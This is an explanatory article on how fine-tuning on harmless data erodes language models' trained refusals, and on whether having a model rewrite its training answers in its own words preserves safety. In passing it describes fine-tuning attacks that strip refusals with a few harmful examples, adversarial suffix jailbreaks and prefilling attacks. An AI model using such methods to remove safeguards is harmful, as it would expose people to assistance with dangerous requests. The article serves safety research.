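# Does fine-tuning on text a model would not have written itself erode its safety?

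## How fine-tuning moves a model, and why improbable answers move it more

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) To write an answer, it draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the model gives high probability to the kind of text its developers want.

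Developers train an assistant in stages. Pretraining on an enormous body of text produces a model that will continue almost any text, including a request for a bomb recipe. Later stages, which include safety training, turn it into an assistant. In safety training, the developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests being refused, or has people rate its answers and trains it towards the highly rated ones (reinforcement learning from human feedback). If a user then asks for a racist tweet, the model apologises and declines to help. Researchers in this field measure safety mainly by such refusals.

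Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and often somebody other than the developer does it. A hospital wants answers in its own format, or a start-up wants a model that calls its software correctly, so it collects a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, attaches to each the answer it would like, and trains on the pairs. The most common recipe is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of those fixed answers. The answer that training pushes the model to reproduce for a given prompt is the target. The safety-trained model as it stood before the fine-tuning is the starting model. For a prompt $x$ and a target made of the words $y_1, \dots, y_n$, SFT adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

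$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each word of the target, given the prompt and the words before it. The loss is zero only when every word has probability 1, and it grows without limit as the probability of any single word approaches zero.

Many of the experiments leave most of the model's weights unchanged. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. It replaces a large weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$ and trains only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that means training about 65,000 numbers (at rank 8) instead of nearly 17 million. Freezing the original weights does not guarantee that the safety training stored in them keeps its effect, because the correction can undo it. *RefusalGuard*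 (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after plain LoRA training on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, though a smaller loss than after training on harmful examples.

### How researchers score safety

The standard safety test is to send the model a fixed list of harmful requests. The safe rate is the share that the model refuses or answers safely, and the compliance rate is the share that it fulfils. Papers on attacks often report the compliance rate as the "attack success rate".

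Counting refusals requires a rule for what a refusal is. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 440 unsafe instructions, counts an answer as fulfilment if it has substantial content that directly assists with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. Everything else is a refusal, including an answer that begins "Sure" and then offers nothing useful.

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so a program usually applies the rule. The simpler method is keyword matching, which marks an answer as unsafe if it contains no stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The other method takes more computation and uses a judge model, a second language model that reads the request and the answer and gives a verdict. Xie and colleagues labelled about 7,000 answers themselves and compared the automatic methods with their own labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects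 for chance agreement (0 for chance, 100 for perfect agreement). Keyword matching scored 37.3, and GPT-4o, as a judge, scored 78.9. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 81.0 after training on 2,640 of the human labels.

That gap matters more than usual in studies of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes style. A model that has learned to answer tersely may refuse a harmful request in four words without apologizing, and keyword matching will count that refusal as a loss of safety, as it will a garbled non-answer.

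An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on which judge scores the answers and where the cutoff is set. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight evaluators over identical outputs. One of the authors also hand-labelled 1,040 of the answers, which came from one attack on two Meta models. On those answers, the attack's success rate was 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3 according to the HarmBench classifier, but 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation tool. The two evaluators therefore ranked the models in opposite order, while the hand labels showed little difference between them. Changing the cutoff of a single judge also changed the result. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and counting every answer at 3 or above as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, which matches the hand labels, while counting only the 5s gave 1.3%.

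Chance also affects the results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning the same model on the same data five times, changing only the random seed. In the worst case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes over the training data, the compliance rate ranged from 73% to 82%. A difference of a few points between two methods, each run once, is therefore weak evidence that the methods differ, and safe rates from different papers can hardly be compared unless the papers use the same judge and list of requests.

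### The founding observation

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, later presented at ICLR 2024, that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Much of the paper concerns deliberate attacks. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 1.8% to 88.8%. The more surprising finding, about harmless data, comes from a control experiment with no attack.

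For that experiment they trained two safety-trained models for one epoch (a single pass over the data) on Alpaca and Dolly, two general-purpose sets of instructions and answers that a well-meaning developer might use. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a Meta model with extensive safety training, which they trained with Meta's recommended settings. They tested every model on 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that the providers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

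| Starting model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The rates before training differ between rows for the same model because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction at the head of a conversation. The rates count only 5s, the strict convention that gave such a low figure in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, so they may well be on the low side. Keyword matching on the GPT-3.5 Turbo outputs also showed a rise on Alpaca, from 11.2% to 44.6%, so the choice of judge affects the size of the effect but not its direction.

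In the same experiments, fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca generally did more damage with a higher learning rate (the size of each training step) and smaller batches. More training did not always make things worse. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on Alpaca, its harmfulness rate was 31.8% after one epoch, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, which they say made the model worse at answering any request, including harmful ones.

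These models are from 2023, but the effect persists in later ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) starts from the same effect and notes that the rise in unsafe answers sometimes levels off after as few as 100 harmless training examples.

Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why fine-tuning on arithmetic problems or recipe questions might erode safety. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks lose old abilities as they learn new ones. The other was a tension between being helpful and being harmless, so that more training in helpfulness reduces harmlessness. Neither explanation considers who wrote the answers. Yet people wrote Dolly, and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, wrote Alpaca, so the models being trained had to imitate somebody else's prose. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) attributes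 forgetting, including the loss of refusals, to the gap between the text in the dataset and the text the model would have produced. Its remedy, covered in the next section, is to have the model restate each answer in its own words before training on it.

### Measuring how improbable an answer is

The distribution gap is the improbability of the targets under the starting model, and researchers measure it in two ways.

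Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word. Suppose a target has four words and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.9. The negative natural logarithms are 0.105, 0.223, 2.996 and 0.105, with an average of 0.857, so the perplexity is $e^{0.857} \approx 2.36$. The text is roughly as hard to predict as a steady choice among 2.36 equally likely words. Perfectly predictable text has perplexity 1. Replacing the third word with one that fits the sentence equally well but has probability 0.7 lowers the perplexity to about 1.22. The one improbable word accounted for most of the total negative log-probability, which is typical. A human answer may match the model's own phrasing nearly everywhere and still have high perplexity because of a few words.

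*ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that, under the small model Qwen3-1.7B, safety examples the model had generated itself had a perplexity of 1.55, while those from an external set, STAR-1, had a perplexity of 7.35.

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two whole probability distributions rather than scoring one text. If the targets use word $i$ with frequency $q_i$ and the model gives it probability $p_i$, then

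$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ are in general different numbers.

Perplexity and $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ are related but not interchangeable. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model $p$ assigns to text drawn from $q$. That average equals the entropy of $q$ (how varied the text is) plus $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$. Low perplexity can therefore mean that the targets are close to the model's own distribution, or merely that they are monotonous and easy to guess.

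### The push on each word

Before it outputs probabilities, the model computes a raw score for every word in its vocabulary, called a logit. Write $z_i$ for the score of word $i$. The probabilities follow from the scores by the softmax formula, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the next word of the target is word $k$, the loss at that position is

$$-\log p_k = -z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiate this with respect to each score. The second term gives $p_i$ for every word, and the first gives $-1$ for the target word only. So the gradient is $p_i - 1$ for the target word and $p_i$ for every other. If the training set has many targets for this position, and they use word $i$ with frequency $q_i$, the average gradient on its score is simply

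$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - q_i$$

Training moves each word's score against its gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the score and a negative one raises it. The size of the gradient is the difference between the probability the model gives the word and the word's target probability.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words and opens its answers with them at probabilities $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. If people wrote the targets and always open with the third word, then $q = (0, 0, 1)$ and the gradient is $(0.7, 0.2, -0.9)$, which pushes the model strongly towards a word it rarely used. If the model restated the human answers first, and the restated versions open with the three words at frequencies $(0.8, 0.15, 0.05)$, the gradient is only $(-0.1, 0.05, 0.05)$. If the targets are unedited samples from the model itself, then $q = p$ on average and the gradient averages to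 zero.

A fourth case belongs beside these three, the one where the targets always open with the word that the model already considers most likely:

| Targets for the first word | $q$ | Gradient $p - q$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers, always the third word | (0, 0, 1) | (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| Rewritten targets | (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.03 | 1.90 |
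| Always the model's most probable word | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.36 | 1.43 |
| Unedited samples from the model | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2.23 |

Perplexity and KL divergence both place the human answers far from what the model would write, but they rank the other rows differently. The model's own samples have higher perplexity than the rewritten targets, which have higher perplexity than the monotonous targets in the third row, yet only training on the samples leaves the model unchanged. Most of the evidence on this topic relies on perplexity, which is easier to compute because it requires only the text and the model. That works for large gaps, but perplexity is a rough guide to small ones, and the targets with the lowest perplexity are not necessarily the ones that change the model least.

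The same arithmetic applies to each word of a longer answer. In the four-word target above, the push on each target word's score is one minus the word's probability, which gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.95 and 0.1. The third word supplies 70% of the total. The swap to a likelier word reduces the push on that word to 0.3 and the total by nearly half.

The gradient on a weight $\theta$ is the gradient on the scores passed back through the network, $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)\, \partial z_i / \partial \theta$, so a larger gap between $p$ and $q$ generally means a larger change in the weights, though not in strict proportion. *MixSD* (2026) argues that a model can learn words it already considers likely with very little change to its weights, whereas unlikely words force updates that disrupt its existing abilities.

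The experiments in that paper measured abilities in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, not refusals. They taught models invented facts, using either the bare correct answers or answers that the starting model had written after seeing the correct ones. Qwen3-4B's average score on five unrelated tests was 82.6 before training, 43.2 after training on the bare answers and 76.4 after training on the model-written ones. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 72.2, 46.1 and 66.7. But the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, started at 56.5 and did worse with the model-written answers (8.6) than with the bare ones (14.3). Its score reached about 40 only when the training answers also included words that the model had chosen without seeing the fact.

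### Where the targets come from

On-policy training uses text sampled from the model as it currently is. Off-policy training uses text from any other source, including people, another model or an earlier version of the same model. Self-distillation trains a model to match the output of a copy of itself, which usually sees extra context such as a correct answer.

By these definitions, a stored file of the starting model's own answers is on-policy only for the first training step, because the model then changes while the file stays the same. Reinforcement learning stays on-policy throughout because it samples fresh attempts at every step and reinforces the good ones. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes the difference in terms of KL divergence, with SFT minimising forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ in the notation used here, and reinforcement learning minimising reverse KL.

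### What the argument leaves open

The zero in the last row of the table is an average over many samples, and a single sample's gradient is not zero. When the model happens to open with the third word, which it does one time in ten, that example gives the gradient $(0.7, 0.2, -0.9)$, the same as the human answers gave. These gradients cancel over many samples, but a fine-tuning set normally holds only one answer per prompt. Each further epoch pushes the model towards that same answer, so it gradually memorises what began as a chance draw. Fraser and colleagues saw a mild version of this. A model they trained on its own answers lost far less safety than one trained on the original answers, but after enough epochs it was slightly less safe than when it started.

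The sampling method also matters. Many people generate answers at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable word. The model wrote these answers itself, but they belong in the third row of the table, not the fourth, and training on them sharpens the model's existing habits.

A small gradient does not guarantee a small step, either. Qi and colleagues (for Llama) and Fraser and colleagues trained with variants of Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so making every gradient ten times smaller does not make the steps ten times smaller. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that forgetting depends on the learning rate as well as the data, and that low rates can reduce it but require many more training steps. Qi and colleagues' finding about learning rates and batch sizes is consistent with this. *MixSD* finds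 that the distance the weights move poorly predicts forgetting. Forgetting correlated far more strongly with a measure that counts movement more heavily in directions where a small change in the weights alters the model's outputs a lot.

The biggest gap in the argument is that all of the arithmetic concerns the harmless prompts in the training set, while safety concerns harmful prompts that never appear there. The two are linked because the model uses the same weights for both, and there is some evidence that change on one task predicts damage on others. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the new task only, and found that it predicted the loss of ability on unrelated tasks well. A fitted curve explained 96% of the variation in a toy image problem and 71% in language models. This divergence measures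 how far the model has moved after training, whereas the distribution gap measures how far away the targets were beforehand. Shenfeld and colleagues say that they do not fully understand the mechanism, and they tested general knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding, but not refusals.

Refusals could easily behave differently, as an invented example with two weights shows. Suppose a model opens every answer with either "Sure" or "Sorry", and the log-odds of "Sure" are $a$ for a harmless request and $a - b$ for one that looks dangerous. With $a = 3$ and $b = 7$, the model says "Sure" to 95% of harmless requests and 2% of dangerous ones. It is then fine-tuned on harmless requests whose answers all open with "Sure". These targets are highly probable, with a perplexity of about 1.05 at that position. Enough training might raise $a$ from 3 to 6 and leave $b$ unchanged, since the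 training data contains no dangerous requests. The model would then say "Sure" to 99.8% of harmless requests, which is a small change, but to 27% of dangerous ones.

Real models have billions of weights, and nobody knows how far answering ordinary questions and answering dangerous ones depend on the same weights, as they do in this example. But the example illustrates the worry. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) proposes that trained refusals are a narrow mode of the model's output, poorly connected to the rest of what it says and therefore easy for later training to override. Refusal also depends heavily on the first few words of the answer, where "Sure" competes with "Sorry", and several of the rival explanations discussed later start from that fact. If either point is right, a model can lose refusals even when its answers to harmless prompts change too little to notice, and only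 a test on harmful requests will show whether it has.

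## Rewriting the training answers in the model's own words

If training on improbable targets erodes refusals, the obvious remedy is to make the targets more probable and leave the rest of the training alone. Yang and colleagues do this with Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), in which the starting model restates the training answers before training begins. For a prompt $x$ with a reference answer $y$, SDFT has four steps.

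1. Show the starting model the prompt and the reference answer together, and have it write an answer of its own, $\tilde y$.
2. Check the new answer. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final number and compares it with the number in the reference.
3. If the new answer passes, use it as the target. If it fails, keep the reference answer as the target.
4. Fine-tune on these targets in the usual way, with only the prompt as input.

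The prompt in the first step gives the model an instruction and a reference answer, followed by "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response." The slightly different prompt for arithmetic describes the model as an expert in mathematics and ends with "Great! Let's think step by step", which the model then continues.

Write $\tilde y'$ for whichever answer survives the third step. The loss is then

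$$L = -\log p(\tilde y' \mid x)$$

which is the ordinary SFT loss with a different target. The reference answer is part of the input when the model writes $\tilde y$, and it is absent when the model trains on $\tilde y$. Because of that difference the model can still learn something, since the rewritten target carries content from the reference that the model might not have produced alone. For the same reason, rewriting narrows the distribution gap without closing it. Averaged over the answers the model might write with the reference in view, the extra improbability of those answers once the reference is gone is

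$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y}\big[\log p(\tilde y \mid x, y) - \log p(\tilde y \mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The gap left after rewriting is zero only if the reference makes no difference to what the model writes, in which case the model had nothing to learn from it. Rewriting can remove the surprise that comes from another writer's phrasing, but not the surprise that comes from new content. On their conference poster, Yang and colleagues advise choosing a dataset in an area where the model underperforms. The reference has the most to add there, so the remaining gap should also be largest.

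The amount of rewriting varies across the printed examples. The model expanded a one-sentence Alpaca answer naming three types of machine learning into a numbered list with a short paragraph on each. For a request to write a function call, it copied the correct call unchanged and added an explanation. For a GSM8K problem about money earned from washing cars, it kept all three calculations in their original order and joined them with "so" and "therefore".

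Rewriting also preserves mistakes and adds new ones. A Dolly reference answer lists Tennessee as a city, and the model's version repeats the error. In an answer about Python, the model wrote that the expression `a[1:3:2]` returns the elements at positions 1, 3 and 5 of a list, but it returns only the element at position 1. Comparing final numbers cannot catch either kind of mistake.

### How much safety rewriting saved

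Most of the experiments use LoRA at rank 8 to fine-tune Llama-2-7b-chat, the smaller of the two models that Qi and colleagues had used. Yang and colleagues took 2,000 random examples each from Alpaca, Dolly and MagiCoder (programming problems), and 20,000 from OpenHermes, a collection of mostly GPT-4 answers whose makers had removed refusals. They used the full training sets of GSM8K, OpenFunctions (function calls) and LIMA, a curated set covering many topics. Training ran for five epochs on GSM8K and OpenFunctions and two on the others. For each dataset, they trained one model on the original answers and one on the rewritten answers, with nearly all settings the same.

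The safety test uses AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, and scores the answers by keyword matching. The raw safe rate is the share of safe answers to the plain instructions. For the jailbreak safe rate, Yang and colleagues appended to each instruction an adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking text that an automated search found to make models comply. Before fine-tuning, the model's raw safe rate was 99.81% and its jailbreak safe rate was 88.85%. The table gives both rates after training. The "recovered" columns, calculated here from these rates, give the share of the safety loss from ordinary fine-tuning that rewriting prevented.

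| Fine-tuning data | Raw, original answers | Raw, rewritten | Recovered | Jailbreak, original answers | Jailbreak, rewritten | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 81.73 | 96.35 | 81% | 26.54 | 72.69 | 74% |
| Alpaca | 86.54 | 96.15 | 72% | 52.69 | 86.15 | 93% |
| LIMA | 81.35 | 94.42 | 71% | 58.08 | 78.08 | 65% |
| OpenHermes | 91.54 | 95.96 | 53% | 61.54 | 87.50 | 95% |
| GSM8K | 82.12 | 87.12 | 28% | 54.81 | 65.58 | 32% |
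| MagiCoder | 96.73 | 97.88 | 37% | 83.65 | 88.65 | 96% |
| OpenFunctions | 98.27 | 99.23 | 62% | 87.31 | 94.42 | over 100% |

The percentages for MagiCoder and OpenFunctions mean little, because ordinary fine-tuning did little damage there. On OpenFunctions it lowered the raw number of safe responses by only eight out of 520 requests, and rewriting recovered five of those. The results for Dolly, Alpaca and LIMA are more informative, because ordinary fine-tuning lowered the raw safe rate by 13 to 18 points on these datasets, and rewriting recovered 70% to 80% of that.

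Three further pairs of runs vary the model or the training method:

| Starting model and training | Data | Raw: start, original answers, rewritten | Jailbreak: start, original answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, all weights trained | GSM8K | 99.81, 84.62, 88.46 | 88.85, 37.31, 63.46 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat, LoRA | GSM8K | 99.81, 94.42, 97.31 | 98.85, 88.27, 94.42 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LoRA | OpenFunctions | 95.58, 88.85, 92.12 | 94.81, 79.81, 96.15 |

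Yang and colleagues give one figure per condition and don't report the spread over random seeds. In the worst case that Fraser and colleagues tried, changing the seed alone moved the compliance rate by nine points, so a gain of three to five points in any one of these rows is weak evidence. The consistent direction is stronger evidence, since rewriting came out ahead in all ten comparisons on both the raw and the jailbreak test. If each comparison were a coin toss, rewriting would win all ten on the raw test about once in a thousand tries.

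On these datasets, the models trained on rewritten answers improved about as much as those trained on the original answers, or more, so learning less doesn't explain why they stayed safe. Accuracy on function calls rose from 19.6% to 34.8% with the original answers and to 36.6% with the rewritten ones. On GSM8K, it rose from 29.4% to 31.9% with the original answers and to 34.4% with the rewritten ones. After training on MagiCoder, accuracy on a programming test rose from 13.4% to 18.9% with the original answers and to 18.3% with the rewritten ones.

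Rewriting the answers made a much larger difference to general helpfulness than to task accuracy. Yang and colleagues measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 varied instructions with those of text-davinci-003. The starting model won 66% of these comparisons, compared with 23% after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K and 67% after fine-tuning on rewritten GSM8K answers. Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed under either kind of training. So "forgetting" may be a slightly misleading word for what ordinary fine-tuning did. The models kept their knowledge but lost their way of answering, including their refusals, as one would expect if the problem comes from imitating someone else's style.

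The Dolly row in the first table, which makes the strongest case for the method, appears to combine results from two different models. Yang and colleagues tested two wordings of the rewriting request on Dolly. Asking the model to use the reference answer "as a guide" gave a raw safe rate of 97.31%, a jailbreak safe rate of 72.69% and an AlpacaEval win rate of 57.52%. Asking it to "refer to" the reference answer gave 96.35%, 69.62% and 61.60%. The row in the table has 96.35%, 72.69% and 61.60%, which matches the first wording on the jailbreak rate and the second on the other two. The conclusion still holds, because rewriting recovered 86% of the raw loss and 74% of the jailbreak loss with the first wording, and 81% and 69% with the second.

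The scoring is a bigger worry. Keyword matching misses refusals in unfamiliar wording, and a model trained on its own phrasing is more likely to keep the stock refusal phrases than one trained on other people's. The scores may therefore exaggerate the advantage of rewriting, and the published figures are not enough to work out by how much.

The jailbreak scores also have a weakness, which Yang and colleagues partly acknowledge by listing fixed suffixes among their study's limits. In two cases, the model trained on rewritten answers resisted the suffixes better than the starting model did, at 94.42% against 88.85% for Llama-2 on OpenFunctions and 96.15% against 94.81% for Llama-3. It would be surprising if a few thousand function calls had made either model more cautious. More probably, an attack string found by searching against one set of weights works less well once those weights change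 for any reason. A new search against each fine-tuned model might show that all of them are weaker than these numbers suggest.

### Mixing rewritten and original answers

Comparing two models per dataset shows that rewriting helps, but not why. To investigate the cause, Yang and colleagues also trained on blends, replacing anywhere from none to all of the original answers with rewritten ones. They then had each fine-tuned model answer the AdvBench requests and measured how far its answers had drifted from the starting model's. Two of their measures, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, count word sequences that two texts share. Another compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning. They also measured the distance between the model's weights before and after training.

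As the share of rewritten answers rose, the fine-tuned model's answers stayed closer to the starting model's and its weights changed less. Scores on arithmetic, AdvBench and AlpacaEval all improved. Yang and colleagues also varied the number of training examples, and found that the model drifted further and scored lower when trained on more of them.

Because only the blend changed, this graded response is good evidence that the rewritten answers themselves protect safety. It is weaker evidence that they do so by narrowing the distribution gap. The drift measures compare the fine-tuned model's answers with the starting model's on AdvBench requests. The starting model declined 519 of those 520 requests, so an answer that resembles its own is nearly always a refusal. Drift and loss of safety therefore go together in this experiment partly because they measure the same thing.

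The distance between weights does not have that problem, but *MixSD* found it a poor predictor of forgetting. Yang and colleagues also measured only the model after training, not the distribution gap itself. Rewriting changes an answer's length, layout and tone along with its probability, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes.

### What happened when other groups tried it

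Two other groups have since used the rewriting method as a baseline for their own methods. In *LookAhead Tuning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with short human-written summaries. They tested safety as Qi and colleagues had, using the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI and counting a response as unsafe only if GPT-4 gave it a 5.

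They also used a different jailbreak, called prefilling, in which they began the model's answer with three tokens from a harmful answer and let the model continue. This tests whether a model can still refuse after it has begun to comply.

| | GSM8K: raw safe rate | GSM8K: prefilled safe rate | GSM8K: accuracy | SAMSum: raw safe rate | SAMSum: prefilled safe rate | SAMSum: summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
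| Starting model | 99.39 | 90.30 | 26.69 | 99.39 | 90.30 | 25.07 |
| Original answers | 96.67 | 46.97 | 42.91 | 69.09 | 30.61 | 52.74 |
| Rewritten answers | 96.06 | 61.21 | 34.32 | 92.73 | 52.73 | 30.89 |
| Original answers after a fixed opening | 99.39 | 62.42 | 40.79 | 96.67 | 56.67 | 51.69 |

Rewriting still reduced the loss of safety with a different judge, attack and training settings. On SAMSum, it prevented 78% of the loss measured without prefilling and 37% of the loss measured with it. On GSM8K, there was almost no loss without prefilling, and rewriting prevented 33% of the loss with it, close to the 32% in the original paper.

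The loss in task performance looks quite different from what the original paper reported, though. Rewriting kept only 47% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning in arithmetic and 21% in summaries.

Part of that is an artefact of measurement. The summary score, ROUGE-1, counts the single words that a summary shares with the human one, so a model that has learned to summarise in its own words scores badly even if its summaries are good. The arithmetic result is harder to explain. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, the original answer ends with a marker and the final number on a separate line, whereas the rewritten one ends with a sentence. A scoring program that looked for the marker would miss correct answers, but they describe their metric only as accuracy, so we can't tell whether this happened. It is also possible that Yang and colleagues saw no loss on GSM8K because their ordinary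 fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, against 16.2 for Liu and colleagues, so there was little improvement for rewriting to reduce.

Authors also have less reason to carefully tune a competing method they run as a baseline than to tune their own. The best version of the paper's own method starts every training answer with "Let's solve this problem.", with the prompt specifying that opening so that the model can easily predict it. The rest of the answer stays as a human wrote it. This matched or slightly beat rewriting on every safety measure in the table and kept most of the task gain. If the result holds for models other than Llama-2, the only family tested, rewriting the whole answer may not be necessary for safety.

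Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, re-ran the method on two newer models under the name "Rephrase". Their one change was to drop an example from the training set when its rewritten answer reached the wrong result, instead of putting the human answer back. They trained on MBPP (short programming problems) and MATH (competition mathematics), and measured skills, not refusals. The table gives the percentage change from the starting model's score on the skill it was trained on, and the average percentage change on skills it was not trained on.

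| Starting model | Training data | Other skills, original answers | Other skills, rewritten | Trained skill, original answers | Trained skill, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MBPP | −38.2% | −3.2% | −21.8% | −4.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | MATH | −36.7% | −14.1% | −22.8% | −28.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | MBPP | −34.7% | −5.3% | −2.2% | −9.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | −14.1% | −1.1% | −17.8% | +4.8% |

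Rewriting the answers prevented between 62% and 92% of the damage to other skills. This supports the general mechanism Yang and colleagues proposed, on models they did not test. But the last two columns show that training on the original answers made all four models worse at the skill they were trained on, and training on rewritten answers made three of the four worse.

Wu and colleagues point to invented content as a weakness of the method. They checked only the final result of each rewritten answer, not the reasoning, so a model can train on faulty steps that reach the correct result because the reference supplied it. An advantage of the method is that it takes little compute. The model writes each answer once, which took between 29 and 39 minutes of GPU time per dataset.

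Qi and colleagues put harmful examples into the training data in their deliberate attacks. Neither group did this, nor did Yang and colleagues, so we can only guess how rewriting would affect such examples. Given a bomb recipe as the reference answer, the starting model might refuse to restate it, and training on that refusal would make the model safer. Or it might take the reference as permission and write out the recipe in its own words, and that version would be easier for it to learn than the original. If the check on rewrites counted a refusal as a failure, it would put the harmful answer back. Rewriting protects a model only if whoever runs the training wants to protect it. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could rewrite every customer's data, but an attacker who has the weights would skip the step.

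*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same idea to protect reasoning in the opposite case, when a developer adds safety training to a model that reasons well.

### Why arithmetic recovers least

Rewriting works least well on GSM8K. With LoRA on the 7B model, it recovered 28% of the raw loss and 32% of the jailbreak loss, far less than on Dolly, Alpaca and LIMA. With all the weights trained, the figures were 25% and 51%. Liu and colleagues also found a recovery of about a third on their jailbreak test, so the weak result is probably not due to chance.

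The fallback in the third step is a plausible cause. Whenever the model's version of a solution ended in the wrong number, the human solution stayed in the training set, so the "rewritten" GSM8K data were a blend of the two. The mixing experiment suggests that a blend protects less than fully rewritten data. Yang and colleagues do not report how many rewrites failed. Llama-2-7b-chat solved only 29% of the test problems unaided, so a fair number could have failed, although copying a result from a reference is much easier than finding it.

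Two observations count against the fallback as the main reason. Rewriting restored the whole of the AlpacaEval loss on GSM8K, from 23% back to 67%, and a large remainder of terse human solutions should have left some mark there. It is possible that refusals are simply more fragile than helpfulness and that a small remainder was enough to damage them. The other observation comes from the re-run by Wu and colleagues, who had no human answers left in the data because they dropped every failure. For Gemma 2, rewriting still prevented only 62% of the damage from training on MATH, compared with 92% for MBPP. (Llama 3 went slightly the other way, with 92% for MATH and 85% for MBPP, and these are skills, so the comparison is suggestive at best.)

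Repeated training on the same answers could also matter. The model saw each GSM8K answer five times and each OpenHermes answer twice, which gave it more chance to memorise the GSM8K answers. The total number of weight updates doesn't separate these two runs. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so five epochs in batches of eight come to roughly 4,700 updates, against 500 for Dolly. But the OpenHermes run had 5,000, and there rewriting recovered 95% of the jailbreak loss. Yang and colleagues do not report stopping the GSM8K run after one or two epochs, which would test whether repetition matters.

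The explanation that fits the most evidence is that rewriting can change less in arithmetic solutions. The rewritten car-washing example keeps the reference solution's calculations in the same order, and Wu and colleagues found that rewriting lowered perplexity only a little on MATH but a great deal on the programming problems. A worked solution consists mostly of particular calculations in a particular order. When the model would have gotten a problem wrong by itself, as Llama-2-7b-chat usually did, the correct steps are improbable however it phrases them.

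The model could probably have answered most of the Dolly questions decently on its own, so the reference answers were improbable for it largely because of their wording, which rewriting could change. If this is right, the method protects refusals least when the new data teach the model the most, as with a hard task. Rewriting also could not close the whole distribution gap, which raises the question of what happens when the model writes its training answers with no reference to copy from.

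## The model's own answers compared with answers by people and other models

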